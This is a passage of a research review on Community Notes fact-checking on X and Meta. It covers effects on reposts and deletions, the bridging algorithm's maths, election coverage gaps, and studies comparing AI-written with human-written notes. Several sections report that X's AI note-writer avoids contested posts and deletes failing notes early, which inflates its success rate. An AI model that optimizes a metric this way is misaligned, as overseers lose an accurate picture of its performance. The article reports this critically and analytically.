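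Retweets of the misleading posts fell by 35.5%. But retweets also fell by 39.5% for posts that note writers had described as accurate, which had no visible notes. Something else must have been changing at the time, possibly because Musk took over the company that same month. When the researchers compared the misleading posts with the accurate ones, they found no significant effect.

This contradicts the later study less than it seems to. In that last comparison, retweets fell by an estimated 17% or so, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 41% fall to a 17% rise. The early study was too imprecise to detect an effect of the size that the later one found when it counted all of a post's reposts, including those made before the note.

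By that measure, Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by only 14.9%, from an expected 2,222 per post to 1,792, because they appeared late. Half of a noted post's reposts in the first 36 hours came within about 6 hours, while the median note appeared after 18 hours. If only a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared, a 61% cut in those would reduce the total by roughly 15%. If a note on the Pratt post had been approved at the typical speed, most of the people who were going to share the screenshot would already have done so.

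Chuai and colleagues also estimated, in a simulation, that total reposts would have fallen by 52% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. Notes that arrived after 24 hours made no significant difference. The simulation assumes that a note at two hours would discourage sharing as much as the notes they observed, few of which appeared that early.

### Fewer reposts without changed minds

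Reposts can fall without anyone changing their mind, for instance because the author deletes the post.

Notes do lead authors to delete posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, an earlier version of the 2026 study. X's data showed whether an author had deleted a post but not when, so they couldn't compare deletions before and after a note. Instead, they compared posts whose notes fell just above and just below the helpfulness threshold for being shown, which was 0.40 at the time. A note that scores 0.41 is hardly better than one that scores 0.38, but X shows only the first. If authors delete noticeably more of the posts just above the threshold, the display of the note is the most likely cause.

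The published version put the rise in the odds of deletion at 94%, a little below the earlier 103%. Authors deleted 9.8% of the posts whose notes never appeared, so a 94% rise in the odds gives a deletion rate of about 17%. A separate study, summarised in the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, found a smaller effect, with authors 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose note stayed hidden. Deletion stops the post from misleading anyone new, but it also removes the correction, so people who saw the post earlier can't come across the note later.

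The platform's ranking system may also contribute. X says that a note doesn't affect how it displays the post. But if the ranking system favours posts that attract likes and reposts, a few readers who hold back because of a note will make the post less visible to everyone else, so reposts will also fall among people who never saw the note. This might be one reason the effect grew hour by hour, although the measurements can't separate it from readers losing interest.

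The field studies are good evidence that notes slow the spread of misleading posts, which is useful in itself. Only the survey experiments measured belief directly, and in those, notes outperformed labels by a few points out of 100.

### Angrier replies, loyal followers and unchanged authors

*Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts on X. After a note appeared, anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%. The researchers think repliers were condemning the poster for breaking a social norm. That may discourage some people from posting falsehoods, but the poster and the poster's supporters seem unlikely to change their minds amid such hostility.

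If outrage damaged an author's standing, followers might leave, so Bobek and Pröllochs tracked daily follower counts for 2,142 accounts, from a week before each of 3,516 posts to two weeks after it. Notes appeared on these posts at different times or not at all, so they could compare accounts that had just received a note with accounts that hadn't received one yet. They found no meaningful loss of followers after a note appeared. Followers might have rejected the notes, or they might equally have accepted them and stayed, since people often follow an account because they share its politics or enjoy it rather than because it is accurate.

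People whose posts get notes don't seem to learn much from them either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after each note, again using posts with hidden notes for comparison. After a first note, users posted almost exactly as much as expected, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% less to 2.6% more. The number of posts that an AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged misleading didn't fall.

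If anything, the quarter of authors who had been posting the most misleading material reacted badly to a note, posting 10.2% more afterwards. Their number of misleading posts rose by 8.3%, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The share of their posts that was misleading didn't change, so they seem to have posted more of the same.

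The authors may have become defensive. Something in the news may also have prompted both the noted post and the burst of activity after it, which a study without random assignment can't rule out. Nor did the researchers know whether the authors had read the notes on their posts. This pattern concerns what a corrected author does, whereas the backfire effect concerns what readers believe. A note may well help readers even if it irritates the author.

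### Whether either model is enough

Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a systematic review of 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025. They conclude that community systems are faster and can cover more posts, but that people generally trust professional fact-checkers more. They think neither model performs strongly on all three of trust, scale and impact, and that a hybrid combining the community's speed with expert verification would probably work best.

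This result on trust is compatible with what Drolsbach and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. In their experiment, people trusted experts slightly more than other users when both gave only a verdict, but the explanation in a user's note more than made up the difference. A platform could therefore keep professional fact-checkers and put two or three sentences of their reasoning under the post, instead of a label that readers have to click. On this evidence, that might work as well as a user-written note, though nobody in these studies tested it on a divisive political topic.

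The review's conclusion about speed needs qualifying. Augenstein and colleagues cite one study in which groups of 20 to 30 politically diverse laypeople reached accurate verdicts faster than experts, and another in which the crowd beat the experts in less than 6% of cases. Laypeople can judge a claim quickly when researchers give it to them, but on X they also have to notice the post, write a note and agree that the note should be shown.

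Impact is the hardest of the three to compare, because researchers have mostly measured labels by asking survey participants what they believe, and notes by counting reposts. Comparing a 28% fall in belief from a label with a 61% fall in reposts from a note therefore doesn't show which is better.

Notes written by users already depend to some extent on fact-checkers. Augenstein and colleagues point out that when a claim takes expertise to check, volunteers tend to rely on work that professionals have already published. Vu and Saling cite a report by Maldita, a European fact-checking organisation, which found that notes linking to a fact-checker appear sooner, are more likely to appear at all, and earn more trust from users. Maldita has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because a volunteer who can link to a finished investigation has much less work to do. If Maldita is right,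 a platform that stops paying fact-checkers because it has volunteers may also end up with worse notes.

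## How is a note chosen for display, and which notes never appear?

Most proposed notes never reach readers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes proposed on X by March 2025. Among notes arguing that a post was misleading, X had displayed 11.97%, and raters had agreed to reject another 2.81%. The other 85% had no verdict because too few people from different political camps had rated them.

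A scoring rule keeps notes off the site if they appeal to only one side. The posts that most divide the parties are therefore among the least likely to get a note. X's AI writer now chooses posts and drafts notes to satisfy the same rule.

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Raters on X judge a proposed note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and the algorithm counts these as 1, 0.5 and 0. It could simply average the scores, but then the side that sent more raters would win. Instead it estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's politics and sets that part aside. To do this, it predicts every rating as a sum:

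predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

- The global mean is how favourable ratings are across the whole system.
- The rater term is how generous this particular rater tends to be.
- The note term is how helpful people find this note, whatever their politics.
- The product of the two factors is the political match between rater and note. Raters on the left of X have negative factors. If a note's factor is also negative, the product is positive, and the algorithm expects left-wing raters to like the note more than right-wing raters do.

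The algorithm uses only a record of who gave which rating to which note, with no information about users' politics. It chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to those ratings, so people who often agree end up with similar factors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the factors in 13 countries with a separate estimate of users' politics, based on which members of parliament they follow, and found that the factors reflected the main political divide in every country. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democratic members had positive ones. In Japan and Brazil, the divide also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

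X uses only the note term to decide whether to show a note. The term must meet a cutoff, which was 0.40 when Chuai and colleagues studied deleted posts.

A small example shows why this differs from voting. Suppose the global mean and all the rater terms are zero, left-wing raters have a factor of −1 and right-wing raters a factor of +1. Nine left-wing raters give a note 1 and one right-wing rater gives it 0, so its average rating is 0.9. To match these ratings, the algorithm needs

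note term − note factor = 1 (left-wing raters)

note term + note factor = 0 (right-wing rater)

Adding the two lines gives a note term of 0.5, so the note factor is −0.5. A second note that averages 0.7 among raters on each side has a note term of 0.7 and a factor of zero, so it ranks above the first note even though its overall average is lower.

In this simplified case, the note term is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, however many raters each side has. The first note would stay at 0.5 with ninety left-wing raters instead of nine. If half of a larger group of right-wing raters rated it helpful, the note term would rise to 0.75.

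The real algorithm also penalises large values, to avoid drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. The original design set the penalty on note terms and rater terms five times as high as the penalty on factors, so the algorithm attributes ratings to politics where that explanation fits. With penalties in that ratio added to the example (1 times the square of the note term, 0.2 times the square of the note factor), the two notes score 0.41 and 0.55. The penalty also keeps a note's term closer to zero when it has few ratings. If one rater from each side scores a note 1, its term is 0.67, and with five from each side it is 0.91. According to Miller and colleagues, a note in practice needs about ten ratings before X will show it and about five before X will mark it unhelpful.

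X has added further rules on top of the basic score. Community Notes (2025), the programme's public guide to its ranking as X revised it that March, describes several of them:

- Raters can tag a note as incorrect. If that tag is surprisingly common among raters whom the algorithm would not expect to use it, the note has to reach a higher score, and X may block it altogether.
- X marks a note unhelpful if raters on each side give it an average of 0.4 or less and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less, with at least three raters on each side. Averages of 0.35 on the left and 0.2 on the right would sink a note.
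- X runs several versions of the model on different slices of the ratings, for instance on notes about one topic, and then reconciles the results.

Another rule stops notes with lopsided support. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes how X flags a note if its early ratings split sharply by politics. Such a note can have dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, and still not appear. X keeps listing it as needing more ratings, along with notes that hardly anyone has looked at, because raters from the other side might yet approve it.

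### How AI systems write notes for X

Miller and colleagues describe three checks that a new AI writer's latest 50 drafts must pass before its notes go to raters. At least 95% of the drafts must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse. For the third check, a small language model that X trained on past notes and ratings predicts whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the drafts must score above the 20th percentile of past notes that were shown, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

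These requirements aren't hard to meet, and none of them establishes whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 submitted notes to raters. Of the other 33, only five failed the language model's check, and the rest either didn't produce 50 drafts or passed and published nothing.

After admission, X sets each writer's daily limit by its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that are shown minus the share that are rejected. A writer with 15 notes shown and 5 rejected out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it may submit 500, the maximum. If raters reject eight of its last ten decided notes, the limit drops to two. Under these rules, the average human writer could submit only five notes a day, because raters approve 10.4% and reject 9.0% of human notes with enough ratings to judge, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%.

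The largest AI writer belongs to X itself, and the company calls it the Community Writer. It handles a post in four stages.

1. **Choosing the post.** X supplies lists of posts that users have questioned, by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. A model then predicts which of these posts will end up with a shown note, based partly on the post's text, its engagement and how notes on the same author's earlier posts fared.
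2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and each writes up to three drafts. One version has had extra training on notes that people found helpful. The language model from the admission test then picks the best draft from each.
3. **Filtering.** One filter predicts whether raters will approve the note on that particular post. Another compares it with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. If a note claims that a picture comes from a different event, a third filter requires a source containing exactly the same picture.
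4. **Deleting.** Once a note has three ratings, another model checks every minute whether it is likely to fail, using separate counts of ratings from raters with negative, neutral and positive factors. The writer deletes notes that look hopeless.

Over 28 days in June 2026, the largest list held 682,889 posts. The first model kept 116,649 of them, and the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787. It submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and a note was displayed on 946 of those.

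| June 2–29, 2026 | Community Writer's share |
| --- | --- |
| Notes proposed on X | 41% |
| Notes shown | 52% |
| Views of shown notes | 55% |
| Contributors' ratings used | 22% |

The Community Writer used so few ratings partly because it deletes failing notes early, and partly because raters approve its notes more often than most people's. Its share of views is higher than its share of notes because it is quick. On posts where both it and someone else proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

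AI writers have mostly added to human notes instead of replacing them. In the year to September 2026, the number of notes X shows each day rose by 86%. Among posts with a shown note in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers, and another 30% had no proposed notes from AI writers. Miller and colleagues infer that where only an AI note exists, people saw it, liked it and didn't bother to write another. That is plausible, but volunteers might never have written notes on some of those posts anyway.

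### Which posts go without a note

Elections divide raters, so they are a good test of the rule for displaying notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country and period, which ran from a month before each vote to a week after.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
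| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which nobody of any party defends. The most divisive accounts collected notes that almost never appeared. X had shown a note on about 3% of Elon Musk's posts for which someone had proposed one, and on fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign. (These two figures leave out deleted posts, and authors often delete a post once a note appears, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.)

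A low display rate doesn't prove that X is holding back good corrections. Some election notes are wrong and others present opinion as context, and the rule exists to stop such notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted notes without judging whether the hidden ones were accurate. A better test is to take posts that someone has independently found to be false and check how many have notes. Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found no notes on 93.1% of the false election claims it checked, according to The Straits Times (2026). Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked up posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a corrective note on 20.5% of those on X.

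Some of these posts lack a note because nobody managed to write one. DiResta, who built an AI writer for the midterms, found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials may explain an incident on Facebook, where a person can read the explanation but the bot can't, so the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it. A person who knows the local situation has an advantage in such cases. Notes were written about the Los Angeles mayoral count, but they didn't win approval from both sides. DiResta concludes that on intensely partisan subjects even well-supported notes "often just don't appear".

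Coverage on Meta's platforms looks much worse. Indicator found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts AFP had fact-checked carried a note. The uncorrected posts included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's, and that it puts notes on twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers used to label. Both claims can be true, because volunteers may be correcting different posts from the ones professionals would choose. Mantzarlis found that about a quarter of the notes Meta displayed in the month before the midterms concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to put off limits to its fact-checkers. But outsiders can't calculate what share of the notes proposed on Meta never appears, because Meta, unlike X, doesn't publish those notes.

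Notes also stay hidden because volunteers are reluctant to rate them. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict on X had fewer than ten ratings, about the minimum for display. Rating a note carefully means reading the post, opening the sources and deciding whether they support the note, all without pay. Newcomers also have a reason to avoid contested notes. They earn the right to write notes by rating several notes in line with X's eventual verdict, and ratings on deadlocked notes don't count towards this. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) identify another source of delay. After allowing for ideology, the algorithm gives careful and careless raters equal influence on its estimate of a note's quality.

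Organised groups can make it harder for a note to stay on display. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. The note appeared about three hours after it was proposed. The account behind the post then asked the 160,000 or more subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its helpful status. The ratings might have turned without the appeal, but the researchers found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or a similar one had urged followers to rate notes.

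### What AI writers learn to leave alone

An AI writer that X rewards for approval by both sides has good reason to avoid posts the sides disagree about. Suppose one writer specialises in American elections, another covers everything, and their notes succeed at the 2024 rates in the table above, 6.9% and 14.7%. If raters reject 2% of each writer's notes, their hit rates are 4.9% and 12.7%. Under X's formula, the election specialist may submit 14 notes a day and the generalist 131. The specialist's quota would be the same even if all its notes were accurate.

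The Community Writer avoids contested posts at several stages. The model that selects posts is trained on which past posts ended up with a shown note, so it tends to pass over the kinds of false claims that usually deadlock raters. If a note goes out and early ratings split by party, the deletion model will probably withdraw it before later raters from the other side can approve it. This saves volunteers' time, as X intends, but we can learn little from the Community Writer's success rate about the false posts it never tried to correct.

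AI writers also cover politics. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 15.8% of AI-written notes on political subjects, compared with 5.7% of human ones, according to the R Street Institute. AI writers may have chosen easier political posts, written less provocative notes, or both. Either way, readers probably see more political corrections than they would with volunteers alone, while the most divisive claims go uncorrected about as often as before.

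### The case for showing nothing

Defenders of the rule can reply that a platform has no neutral way to display the accurate notes that the rule hides. In the toy case, an accurate note that left-wing raters love and right-wing raters reject has a note term of 0.5, and so does a false note with the opposite ratings. The ratings don't indicate which note is accurate, and a cutoff low enough to admit one would admit the other. To display only the accurate one, someone would have to decide which side is right, which would bring back the annotator whom many partisans already distrust.

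Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the platform chooses both the cutoff and the strength of the penalties. A stricter platform corrects less but seldom shows a note that looks partisan. DiResta, who has supported the idea of Community Notes since 2022, thinks a correction from the crowd can carry weight with people who distrust official institutions. But the consensus requirement that makes notes seem legitimate also blocked the notes on the Los Angeles count. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reached a similar view from a year of X's data. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) argue in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, their submission to Meta's Oversight Board, that the features which make the system credible also limit it on polarising subjects.

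Withholding notes that only one side approved may protect trust in the notes that do appear, but it is hard to say by how much. In Drolsbach and colleagues' survey, readers trusted notes slightly more than labels, but all of those notes had passed the rating stage, so the extra trust could come from the filter or simply from a good explanation. A study could test this by showing readers accurate notes that only one side had approved and measuring whether the other side then trusted all notes less.

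Missing notes may add to the implied truth effect. In effect, the display rule also lets each party veto corrections of its own favourite rumours, and the party whose influencers spread more false claims gains more from this.

Better sources seem to help with some of these deadlocks. In the United States, X displayed 21.3% of notes that cited a professional fact-check, well above the average for all notes. It displayed 26.9% of these notes when the writer leaned right and 17.6% when the writer leaned left. Left-leaning raters may be more willing to accept a fact-check from a right-leaning writer, or right-leaning writers may cite fact-checkers only in the clearest cases. Volunteers cited a fact-check in just 3.5% of proposed notes, so they could try doing so more often.

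### The platform as the main author

The programme's claim to legitimacy rests on a politically mixed crowd of raters, but they can rate only the notes that someone proposes, and a shrinking number of writers propose them. In autumn 2025 eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In 2026 Indicator reported that eight AI accounts were writing half of them, and described their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, responded that people clearly value the AI notes. DiResta then found that the six AI writers dominating the programme belonged to X itself.

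Human note-writing was already concentrated in a small group. By March 2025, 1% of the roughly 405,000 people with permission to write notes had written 31.2% of the notes. But that 1% is still about 4,000 people with different politics and no common employer, and X can't change how they write by updating a model.

X has somewhat limited its own advantages. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers and faces the same admission test, quota and raters, and X has published its code. But X also sets the quota, compiles the lists of posts, trains the model that judges drafts and maintains the scoring rule. Even if every rater is independent, X strongly influences which false posts raters are asked about.

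That matters most for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. By March 2025 contributors had proposed more than 19,000 notes on over 3,300 of his posts, more than on any other account. Miller and colleagues break down the Community Writer's output by topic and by list, but not by who wrote the posts it corrects. However, X publishes every proposed note with its author's account, and the released code lists the accounts the Community Writer has used. So an outside researcher could check whether it proposes notes on Musk's posts as readily as on similar posts by other people.

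## Do raters on the left and right judge AI-written notes differently?

They do, to some extent. On X, raters in the centre and across most of the left find AI-written notes clearly more helpful than human-written ones. Raters on the right see little difference, and those furthest to the right seem to prefer the human notes. Overall, raters accuse AI notes of bias less often than human notes, but complain more often that AI notes correct posts that didn't need it.

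### A field test on live posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, a version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to cover left, centre and right outlets. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then decided whether the post needed a note, and wrote one if it did. It wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because one seemed unnecessary, and none for another 6.9% because the evidence was too thin.

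The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on about half of the same posts, and 42,521 people gave the two sets 108,169 ratings. X tells raters when an AI wrote a note, which may have affected their ratings.

In the raw results, X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But X passes a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, while a volunteer can write a note at once. On posts that received both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came first. An earlier note has longer to collect ratings and gets a more prominent place. The median human note collected 51 ratings, and the median AI note collected 22. Because the bridging algorithm penalises notes with few ratings, an AI note could miss the cutoff for being shown only because it was late.

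Li and Bakker's main analysis predicts how each person rated each note, so a note doesn't lose points for having few ratings. Their second analysis rescores the notes using only people who rated every note on a post, so the same people judged all the notes being compared.

### How the AI's advantage varies with politics

The main analysis scores ratings from 0 to 1, as the bridging algorithm does. It allows for some notes being better than others and some raters being more generous. It then estimates the rating a note can expect from a rater whose factor is x (negative on the left, positive on the right):

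human note: 0.785 − 0.015x − 0.175x²

AI note: 0.889 − 0.102x − 0.365x²

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the AI's advantage:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²

The first number is the advantage with a rater exactly in the centre. The term in x makes the advantage larger with raters on the left than with those on the right, and the term in x² shrinks it as raters become more extreme in either direction.

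| Rater factor | Human note | AI note | AI advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.625 | 0.626 | +0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.749 | 0.849 | +0.100 |
| 0 | 0.785 | 0.889 | +0.104 |
| +0.5 | 0.734 | 0.747 | +0.013 |
| +1 | 0.595 | 0.422 | −0.173 |

The advantage of AI notes over human ones is largest, at about 0.11, among raters slightly left of centre. On the left it lasts until a factor of about −1. On the right it disappears at about +0.55 and is negative beyond that, so moderate conservatives still like AI notes a little more than human ones, but strong conservatives like them less.

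The exact point where the advantage disappears is uncertain. Li and Bakker fitted the same equation in two other ways. The advantage disappears at about +0.38 when they allow for differences between posts instead of between notes, and at about +0.42 when they don't allow for generous raters or better notes. The tilt towards the left appears in every version. The figures for the most extreme raters depend on the assumption that the advantage follows a smooth curve all the way out.

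Simple averages are kinder to the AI. Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, with the neutral group running from −0.15 to +0.15, and worked out what share of each note's ratings were Helpful:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Among raters on the right, AI notes lead by almost 6 points in these averages, but by only about 1 point when the rating model uses the same three groups. The difference is probably because the averages count every note equally, even one that only a couple of people on the right rated. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes earn better ratings across the political spectrum. That is fair for the three broad groups, but the model doesn't support it for the far right.

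The field test can't show whether distrust of AI caused the right's less favorable response, because every AI note carried the AI label and nobody rated the same note without it. Sources are another possible reason. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% of human notes. Human notes cited posts on X more often (18.7%, compared with 4.2% of AI notes). Conservatives who distrust the mainstream press might rate a note lower because of its links. Notes that cited Reuters got slightly better ratings than others, but that result pools raters of all leanings and might not hold on the right. Differences in which posts got AI notes are a less likely explanation, since the pattern was almost the same on posts that had both AI and human notes.

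### Why better ratings didn't get more notes shown

A lead among centrists is worth less than it seems, because a note needs approval from both sides. Suppose a note's raters are split evenly between the left and the right, all at the same distance d from the centre. The tilt to the left then cancels out, and the AI's average advantage is

0.104 − 0.190d²

With raters at −0.5 and +0.5, the average advantage of AI notes over human ones is 0.057, about half of what it is in the centre. It reaches zero with raters at −0.74 and +0.74. So this model gives little reason to expect an AI note to do better than a human one on a post that attracts mainly strong partisans, such as the one about Pratt's missing votes.

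Comparisons of whole notes fit this. Among people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. Few notes of either kind had enough ratings left to reach the cutoff, and the difference in how many did wasn't statistically significant. Li and Bakker also compared notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, which is effectively no difference in a sample of 405 notes.

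When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, they usually rated them the same:

- 71.0% of these comparisons were ties.
- The AI note won 15.8%.
- The human note won 13.2%.

The AI's lead in scores also depends on how the pairs are weighted. Its note scored higher in 52.3% of all pairs, but in only 46.4% if every post counts equally. Some posts attracted several human notes, and the AI seems to have done best on those.

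Among notes with at least 30 ratings, raters voted down 0.6% of the AI's and 4.6% of the volunteers'. Overall, this AI writer was about as likely as a volunteer to get a note shown, given the same post and the same time, and much less likely to write one that both sides disliked.

### Why a larger study seems to disagree

The R Street Institute compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human ones, all written between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. In Li and Bakker's raw figures, human notes had the higher rate, which was also 18.0%.

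Both results can be right because they cover different posts. R Street counted all volunteer notes, including those on obscure posts that may never get ten raters. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts where their AI had also written one. Several users had flagged each of these posts, which probably means that more people saw it, and the AI had found good evidence against it. Volunteers did twice as well on these posts as they do in general.

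Suppose volunteers write 100 notes on heavily flagged posts, of which X shows 18%, and 900 on other posts, of which it shows 8%. Overall, X shows 9% of their notes. An AI that writes only on the heavily flagged posts and has 13% of its notes shown will beat the volunteers' overall rate but do worse than they do on the same posts. Li and Bakker's AI writer was in this position. X showed 13.1% of its notes, a higher rate than 84.7% of human writers achieved.

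In R Street's data, 17.6% of human notes argued that the post was *not* misleading, a kind of note that AI writers can't submit. These notes may lower the human average. AI writers also differ a great deal. X showed 23.5% of the notes from the most prolific one, while two others did worse than the average volunteer on notes where raters reached a verdict.

R Street prefers a different measure, which counts only notes that raters either approved or rejected:

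success rate = shown ÷ (shown + rejected)

Of the AI notes that raters either accepted as helpful or rejected, 88.8% (5,673 of 6,391) were accepted, compared with 68.5% of human notes. R Street treats this figure as a sign of quality because it ignores notes that had too few raters. But it also ignores notes on which the left and right deadlocked, so a note that divides them doesn't count against its writer. The figure therefore can't show whether AI notes are better at winning agreement from both sides, although it confirms that raters seldom reject them. An AI writer can also raise the figure by deleting notes before raters reject them, as X's own writer does.

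The same problem affects R Street's projection that raters would approve 6,193 more AI notes if they gave enough ratings to 7,040 that had too few. The projection assumes that raters would approve these notes about as often as notes that already have a verdict, but they would surely deadlock on some.

R Street also has a stake in the result. It uses the study to argue against European-style rules on content moderation, for a federal law that would override some state regulation of AI, and for keeping Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. All three arguments are stronger if AI notes work well without regulators. Anyone can check the counts against X's public data, but the interpretation deserves more caution. For instance, R Street's central estimate is that AI writers did $1.73 million worth of fact-checking, at one hour per note and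 $55.11 per hour. That estimate counts all 31,464 notes, including the 82% that X hadn't shown. Counting only the notes X had shown, the same method gives about $0.31 million.

Both studies also cover a period before X's own AI writer became the main source of notes. In the seven months R Street studied, all the AI writers together produced 13.9% of the notes shown. In June 2026, X's writer alone produced more than half, according to Miller and colleagues.

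### What raters praise and criticise

Raters can tick reasons for their rating. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters who liked a note were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2% for human notes) and slightly more likely to credit them with unbiased language (48.3% against 45.5%). The complaints differ more. The table's first two columns come from Li and Bakker's field test and cover ratings of Not Helpful or Somewhat Helpful on the same posts. The other two come from R Street and cover Not Helpful ratings across X.

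| Complaint | AI, field test | Human, field test | AI, all of X | Human, all of X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | 50.6% | 42.4% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 39.2% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | 31.9% | 31.6% |

Critics call AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones. AI notes do better on tone and sourcing, so raters seem to prefer them because they sound less partisan, not because they find them more accurate. The text features that Li and Bakker could measure explain only part of this advantage. AI notes were longer than human ones (36 words against 27), cited more links and were harder to read. Adjusting for those differences, and for negative or toxic wording, lowered the AI's advantage in the centre only from 0.104 to 0.088.

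The AI's advantage also varied with the subject of the post, and was largest where authoritative sources are easy to find. Among centrist raters it was 0.17 on health and medicine, 0.11 on politics and elections, and 0.07 on wars and foreign affairs. On posts containing AI-generated images or video, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The typical problem with AI-written notes is "Note not needed." R Street gives examples of accurate notes that missed the point. One identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. Another correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. AI can also skip posts that need a note. Of the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer judged not to need one, 7.8% later got a human-written note that X showed to everyone.

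Raters may also make this complaint for partisan reasons, since someone who can't fault the facts in a note on an ally's post can still say the post didn't need a note. The published figures pool raters of all leanings, so they don't show whether the right makes this complaint more often than the left.

Few raters explicitly object to AI. Since February 2026, X has also run collaborative notes, in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, classified 10,458 of these suggestions and found that 4.8% objected to the use of AI in Community Notes. But people who dislike AI notes may just ignore them. The median collaborative note attracted 5 raters, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones, and X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes. De and colleagues suggest that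 some volunteers may be averse to working on AI drafts, and others may be put off by having to write suggestions. The people who do take part have more extreme rater factors than other raters, which makes agreement harder.

### An AI that merges human notes

An AI can also combine notes that volunteers have already written. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for posts where several proposed notes had all failed to win approval. A language model writes 100 candidate notes from the existing ones, without adding any new links. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, simulates a jury by predicting how randomly chosen raters would judge each candidate. The system then applies X's scoring rule to those predictions and picks the winner.

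Forty-two paid Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared merged notes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the merged note 75.2% of the time and gave it an average rating of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for the existing note.

That looks far better than the near-tie in the field test, but the comparison was easier. The AI could draw on several people's research, and its notes were compared only with notes that had not yet won approval. The researchers also included only posts where their model predicted that the merged note would win and score above X's cutoff of 0.40. When they ran the participants' ratings through X's algorithm, the merged notes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, so the typical merged note fell short of the cutoff. With so few raters, the algorithm's penalty would have lowered both scores. The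 75.2% also combines raters on the left and right, who may have differed.

In a second test, 20 people compared the chosen merged notes with randomly picked candidates from the same system, and they preferred the chosen ones 61.5% of the time. So predicting how a politically mixed jury will react helps, in addition to whatever the AI gains by summarising well.

### What a rating can't measure

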